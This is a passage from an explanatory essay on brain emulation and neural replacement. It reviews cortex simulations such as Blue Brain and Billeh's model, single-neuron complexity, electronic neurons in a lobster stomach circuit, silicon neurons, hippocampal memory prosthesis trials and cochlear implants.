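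The best-known attempt to simulate cortex, the Blue Brain Project, began in Switzerland in 2005, long before such maps existed. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The project's most important recent model represents part of a young rat's cortex, using 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Each neuron is divided into many compartments and has ion channels tuned to reproduce recordings from real cells.

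The wiring, however, is an informed guess. The team placed cells of 60 shapes at realistic densities, joined them where their branches came close enough, and then removed connections until their numbers matched measurements. Where data for young rats were missing, it used results from mice, adult rats and other areas of cortex.

The finished model produced activity much like that of living cortex, both at rest and after a simulated touch on the whiskers. It also reproduced several laboratory experiments, though the team had used some of them to adjust it. Combining thousands of scattered measurements into one working model was a real achievement, but the result wasn't a copy of any rat's brain. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac complained that the connections were only statistically realistic. As with the simulated lobster circuit, very different settings can give similar activity, so a good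 match doesn't show that the settings are right. No rat's memories had gone into the model, so nobody could test whether it remembered anything.

Yazan Billeh and colleagues ran into that problem with a model of mouse visual cortex in 2020. It had about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons, and the team adjusted the connections until the firing rates matched recordings from live mice. Three years later another group compared the model with a different measurement, the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. It didn't match until they changed the strengths of some connections and added signals from other visual areas. A model that matches one measurement can still have errors that modellers may not find until they test it against another.

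Billeh's team also built a version with the same wiring but made entirely of point neurons. Its firing rates were about as realistic as those of the detailed version, so the extra detail inside the cells did little to improve them.

### How much a single neuron does

Other work suggests that a point neuron leaves out a lot. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large, tree-shaped neuron from a deep layer of rat cortex. They sent random input to its synapses, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict the spikes to the millisecond.

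An artificial network needed between five and eight layers to imitate a real neuron well. The main example had seven layers of 128 units, or nearly 900 artificial neurons for a single real neuron. A single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron.

Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, which let more current through when the nearby membrane is already active. Inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can therefore have a much bigger effect than the same inputs spread across the dendritic tree. A point neuron can't reproduce this effect because it has no branches. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from their detailed model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

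This is good evidence that a single point neuron is a bad substitute for a large cortical cell if the aim is to predict every spike. But a brain model may not need 900 units per neuron, because the number of layers reflects how hard the cell is for one kind of network to imitate. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same cell with a much smaller model, a single unit with many internal memories that fade at different speeds. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the deep network. So modellers can include much of what the branches do without simulating every branch.

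Not every cell needs such treatment. Many neurons in the fly's visual system are so small that their voltage is nearly the same throughout, so Lappalainen and colleagues could treat each one as a single point. The exception was CT1, a huge cell that spans the whole visual area and acts more like hundreds of separate neurons, so they gave it a separate compartment in every column.

Whether the branches matter also depends on what the modeller wants to reproduce. Billeh's point neurons reproduced average firing rates well, but a model can match those averages and still get the timing of individual spikes badly wrong. If a rat's memory of a place depends on which inputs landed together on one branch, a point-neuron model could have realistic average firing rates without retaining the memory. Copying the wiring of a trained animal at both levels of detail and comparing what the copies retain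 would settle this, but nobody has done it yet.

### What a minimal emulation would include

The scales on which Zanichelli and colleagues grade models run from pure simulation to what they call a minimal brain emulation. The table applies them to Shiu's fly, the best existing model of a whole brain in some respects:

| Scale | Shiu's fly | Minimal emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Measured connectome | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
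| Coverage | Nearly the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | Excitatory and inhibitory | Many types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Learning | None | Synapses that change, grow and disappear |
| Neurons | Points | Several compartments each |
| Neuromodulators | None | Several that affect one another |
| Timing | Spikes | Microseconds or faster |

No existing model does well on every scale, and one that did might still be an inaccurate emulation.

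The list's weakness is that it rests partly on an assumption about how much detail is needed. Lappalainen's results suggest that compartments are unnecessary for many small cells, and nobody has shown that a fly's behaviour depends on events lasting microseconds. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which details are essential. Until those experiments are done, the list is best read as a cautious guess about which details to include.

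They also want better tests. An emulation should predict activity, behave correctly in a simulated body, and respond as the animal would when someone switches neurons on or off. Shiu's team did this last test by activating and silencing cells in live flies, and it is much harder to pass by accident than a test that only requires matching a recording.

Several kinds of data are in short supply. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but hardly any of the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how a cell responds. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes synapses visible under an ordinary microscope and lets coloured labels mark particular proteins. In 2025 a team used it to trace neurons in about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex while labelling proteins at the synapses. Sensors exist for only a small fraction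 of the hundreds of neuromodulators. A connectome is a snapshot of a dead animal's brain, so it can't show how the connections change with learning.

Recording neural activity is the hardest part to scale up. The cost of mapping the wiring has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in the original worm project to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see single spikes. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and light scatters too much to show individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Datasets that include both activity and wiring from the same animal are even rarer.

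This is why Zanichelli and colleagues consider data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Shiu's fly brain model takes about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second of activity, so faster chips would do little to improve it. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mouse brain in the foreseeable future. Their plan is to measure everything in worms, fish and flies, learn how to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then apply those rules to mammals.

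The Allen Institute, where one of them works, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fly in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. Hayworth expects even the fly to take years to decades. The shorter estimate depends on finding rules for inferring function from structure, which nobody has yet done for a whole animal. Those rules must also be simple enough to learn from the recordings researchers can make. If the rules hold for flies but not for mice, modellers will need another way to get the missing measurements.

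## Replacing living neurons with artificial ones

Engineers don't have enough data to copy a whole brain, but they can test a copy of a single part by connecting it to living tissue. The neighbouring cells supply everything that nobody has measured, so the artificial part only has to reproduce the function of the part it copies. Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing an entire brain this way. Real experiments have not come close to that, but some have worked.

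### An electronic neuron in a lobster

The California spiny lobster has a circuit of 14 neurons that drives the muscles around part of its stomach in a steady rhythm, moving shredded food towards the gut. In 1999 a team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) damaged this circuit, and the remaining neurons began to fire too irregularly for the muscles to use their signals. When the team replaced a damaged neuron with an electronic one, the normal rhythm returned, according to Abarbanel and Selverston (2000) in *Physics and Medicine*. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) reported the research in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. The electronic neuron's parts cost $7.50 at Radio Shack, according to a UCSD press release (1999).

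The circuit could be cheap because the team ignored most of what goes on inside a neuron. Hundreds of variables affect a lobster cell, but the team found that three were enough to reproduce its voltage. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the equations:

dx/dt = ay + bx<sup>2</sup> − cx<sup>3</sup> − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx<sup>2</sup> − y

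dz/dt = μ(S(x + h) − z)

Here x is the voltage, y a fast current, z a slow current and I a steady input. The other letters are constants. Because μ is about 0.002, z changes far more slowly than x. Each burst of spikes gradually raises z until z is high enough to stop the burst. Then z falls and the next burst begins.

An electronic neuron also has to exchange current with its neighbours. Some of the lobster's neurons have direct electrical connections, in which the current is proportional to the difference between the two cells' voltages. If the electronic cell is at −40 millivolts, the living cell is at −60, and the connection has a conductance of 200 nanosiemens, about the natural value between two of these cells, the equipment injects 4 nanoamps into the living cell through an electrode and takes the same amount from the electronic one. This pulls the two cells' voltages towards each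 other.

Imitating a chemical synapse requires a calculation. In Pinto and colleagues' version, no current flows until the sending cell's voltage rises above −50 millivolts. Above that level, an inhibitory synapse pulls the receiving cell's voltage towards −80 millivolts. A computer can do this in real time by repeatedly reading the voltages and calculating the current to inject. Prinz, Abbott and Marder review this method, called the dynamic clamp, in *The dynamic clamp comes of age*.

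The exchange helps explain why the rhythm came back. On their own, the electronic neurons fire in chaotic bursts, as isolated lobster neurons do. Pinto and colleagues connected two electronic neurons and gradually strengthened the link on a scale from 0 to 1. Below about 0.2, they were mostly independent. Between 0.3 and 0.8, their bursts became regular, and above 0.8 they stayed in step but became chaotic again. Pairs of living cells behaved similarly. A regular rhythm can therefore come from two irregular cells correcting each other. For this to happen, the replacement must respond to its neighbours as well as drive them.

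The copy could still work when the values of its electronic components were off by about 5 per cent. This is some evidence for the scale separation that brain emulation needs, though the team could also adjust the shape of the artificial cell's signal to suit each living neuron it was connected to.

Restoring a rhythm is a fairly low standard, however, since a heart pacemaker does it without resembling a heart cell. Living tissue may also make up for a replacement's faults. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder added a model neuron that slowed the lobster's rhythm, and the living part of the circuit responded by speeding up. The electronic cell also exchanged only current. It had no receptors for the neuromodulators that alter this rhythm in a living lobster, so the experiment did not test most of the functions on Cao's list.

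UCSD announced that the next step would be to replace the other neurons one by one, but the results from 2000 fall well short of that. Other hybrids have used mammalian cells. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes how Gwendal Le Masson and colleagues rebuilt a circuit between the thalamus and the cortex by connecting living neurons from the thalamus to model ones. Feedback from the circuit's inhibitory cells could block sensory signals from reaching the cortex, much as happens in sleep.

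### Silicon neurons fitted to rat cells

The lobster team designed its circuit for one small family of cells. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) present a more general way to copy a neuron's electrical behaviour onto a chip. They injected a complicated, varying current into a rat neuron and recorded its voltage for about a second. A program then searched for the chip settings that best reproduced the recording. The chip's circuits imitate ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, and the settings determine how strongly and quickly each type of channel responds.

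The researchers copied two kinds of neuron, one from the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and one from the part of the brainstem that controls breathing. They predicted the neurons' voltages under 60 different currents by solving the chip's equations on an ordinary computer, and found 94 to 97 per cent agreement with the real voltages. Tests on a simpler chip had shown that the equations describe the hardware well.

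The headline figure overstates how closely the copy matches the neuron, because a neuron spends most of its time between spikes. If a cell rested at a constant voltage and fired ten times a second, with each spike a triangle lasting 2 milliseconds, a model that never fired would score about 92 per cent on the measure Abu-Hassan and colleagues used. They also report a stricter measure of whether the spikes coincide, on which chance would score 0 and a perfect match 100 per cent. In the examples they give, the hippocampal copy scored 29 and 43 per cent on this measure, and the respiratory copy scored 56 and 71 per cent.

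Some of that shortfall may come from noise in the living cell. Abu-Hassan and colleagues point out that a real neuron given the same steady current twice does not fire at exactly the same times. The fairest test would compare the copy's errors with the cell's own variation, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for whole brains.

The copies also leave out the dendrites, because the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body. They have no synapses that learn, and the team did not connect them to living tissue. But they use very little energy. The artificial respiratory neuron uses 579 picojoules per spike. If power fell in proportion to firing rate, 86 billion of them firing once a second would need about 50 watts, not far from the brain's 20.

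Newer devices have made it easier to connect artificial neurons to living cells. In 2025 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported artificial neurons made with protein nanowires from a bacterium. *Neurônios artificiais que se comunicam com células vivas* (instHub, 2025) reports that these neurons work at 0.1 volts, about the voltage of a real neuron's signals, while earlier designs needed much higher voltages and up to 100 times the energy. *Ce dispositif artificiel se comporte comme un neurone* (2026) describes a light-sensitive device from McGill University that imitates a neuron at nanometre scale.

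Some artificial neurons can stimulate living tissue. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes a system by Gerasimova and colleagues with two electronic oscillators joined by a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Its signals produced electrical responses in living brain tissue, but an ordinary electrode can also stimulate neurons. To show that the device can replace a neuron, the researchers would have to remove a cell and use the device to restore what the tissue did before.

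### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

Theodore Berger and colleagues have come closer to replacing part of a mammal's brain. In the hippocampus, a region called CA3 sends signals to a neighbouring region, CA1, as an animal forms a memory. Their device records spikes in CA3, predicts which spikes should follow in CA1, and delivers electrical pulses to CA1 at the predicted times.

The prediction doesn't require a theory of memory. *Memory Prosthesis* lists the model's five parts, which fit together roughly like this for each CA1 cell:

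w = u + a + ε, and the cell fires if w ≥ θ

Here u is the effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the cell's own last spike, and ε is random noise. Their sum, w, represents the cell's voltage below the firing threshold, θ. Suppose the threshold is 1. One CA3 spike might contribute 0.4, too little to trigger the cell. Two spikes close together might contribute 1.2, more than twice as much, because the nonlinear model can give extra weight to particular combinations. If the cell has just fired, a might be −0.3, lowering the total to 0.9, and the cell would not fire. The researchers fit these effects to recordings from each individual.

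In the most impressive test, the researchers trained rats to remember which lever they had just pressed and, after a delay, press the other one. When a drug blocked the connection between CA3 and CA1, the rats chose correctly less than half the time, no better than guessing. With the implant running, they were right more than 90 per cent of the time. According to MIT Technology Review's *A First Step Toward a Prosthesis for Memory* (2011), the implant consisted of a small chip and 32 electrodes.

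In this case, an artificial link restored a function that the rats had lost, but the task had only two answers and the block was temporary. Discover's *Brain Implant Restores Memories in Rats by Recording & Playing Them Back* points out that the method also depends on signals recorded while the animal's memory was working, and that a patient with severe memory loss may no longer produce signals strong enough to record.

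Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported the first human trial in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. The patients already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. They looked at a picture, then had to pick it out from several others after a delay. Stimulating CA1 in the predicted pattern improved their performance on this task by 37 per cent and on a later recognition test by 35 per cent. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60 correct answers to 81 would count as 35 per cent. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn against generalising from groups as small as the trial's eight patients.

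A larger analysis found smaller gains. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, studied 25 people with epilepsy, some of whom had also had head injuries. They stimulated CA1 for four seconds as each picture appeared, and tested recognition at least 15 minutes later without any stimulation:

| Patients | No stimulation | Pattern from the model | Random or mismatched pattern |
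|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder injuries | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The last column matters most because random pulses should also have helped if any electrical stimulation improved memory. Instead, they had little effect in one group and apparently made memory worse in the others, so the pattern seems to carry useful information. However, the figures are uncertain by several percentage points. The researchers also left out pictures of buildings after finding that one version of their model consistently worsened memory for them.

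That version uses a fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools, instead of predicting CA1's firing moment by moment. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested it on 14 patients. Among 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in 9 and got worse in 5. With all categories combined, three patients improved and four got worse. Each patient saw only six or seven stimulated pictures per category, so one more mistake could change a score by about 15 percentage points. Results were best in the six people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category.

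None of these human trials replaced any part of the hippocampus. The patients still had their own CA3 and CA1, and most could recognise most of the pictures without help. In the 2024 trial, the device stimulated at most 16 sites in a region with millions of neurons, and only while the patient was looking at a picture. The patient's brain still had to store the memory and retrieve it later. To replace CA1, a device would have to produce all the signals the rest of the brain needs from it, including during recall. If that device were switched off, the patient would lose the abilities that depend on CA1. Roeder and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that a true memory prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus.

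### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant takes over from the hair cells of the inner ear, which turn sound into nerve signals and no longer work in many deaf people. The implant's processor divides sound from a microphone into frequency bands and sends pulses to between 12 and 22 electrodes in the inner ear. Each electrode's pulses follow the changing loudness of one band. A healthy ear uses about 3,500 inner hair cells, connected to some 30,000 nerve fibres. More than a million people have received an implant, and many of them can follow speech in a quiet room without lip-reading.

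Speech remains understandable after this crude treatment because it contains more detail than listeners need. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues removed nearly all the fine detail from recorded speech, leaving only the changes in loudness within a few frequency bands. People with normal hearing could still understand most of it with three or four bands. Implant users generally have difficulty with music and with following one voice in a noisy room, because both require finer detail.

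The cochlear implant is good evidence that an artificial part can be useful without matching living cells in every respect. It has no metabolism and releases no neurotransmitters, yet people use one for decades. But it sits at the edge of the nervous system, where signals travel mainly in one direction, and it needs a working auditory nerve. The brain also does most of the adapting, and the device does not have to learn a language. Adults usually take months to adjust to the new signal, and children born deaf do much better if they receive the implant in their first few years.

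A replacement for part of the cortex or hippocampus would have to do some of the learning itself, because learning is much of what those regions do. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes the task as restoring a damaged region's output from the input it still receives. In a healthy brain, the relationship between input and output changes with experience, so a device that kept this relationship fixed would gradually become out of date.

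### A stronger test

A convincing experiment would replace a whole circuit in an animal and then test whether the animal can learn something new. Researchers might record all the signals entering and leaving CA1 in a rat, then remove the region on both sides of the brain and confirm that the rat had lost the abilities that depend on it. They would then connect a device whose internal links change with use and try to teach the rat tasks that were not part of the original recordings. The experiment should last for months, because failures of growth and long-term memory take time to appear.

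The results would mean little without several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it would help to rule out |
|---|---|
| The device switched off | Other parts of the brain have taken over the job |
| The same number of pulses in a scrambled pattern | Any stimulation would have helped |
| The device's links frozen | The living tissue is doing all the learning |
| Healthy rats learning the same tasks | The device works, but much worse than the original |

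This is far beyond current technology. A rat has several hundred thousand CA1 neurons on each side of its brain, while the 2011 implant had 32 electrodes. Completing UCSD's original plan would be a more realistic start. Engineers could replace all 14 neurons in a lobster's stomach circuit, which does little learning, and see whether the animal still digests its food. They could make the test harder by changing the temperature or adding neuromodulators and checking whether the artificial circuit responds as the living one does.

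A failure would be hard to interpret at first, because poor electrodes could cause it as easily as a missing property of living cells. But engineers could add functions to the artificial neurons one at a time, such as sensing dopamine or growing connections, and see which restored the lost ability. These experiments would test Cao's objection by showing whether each added function matters for the task.
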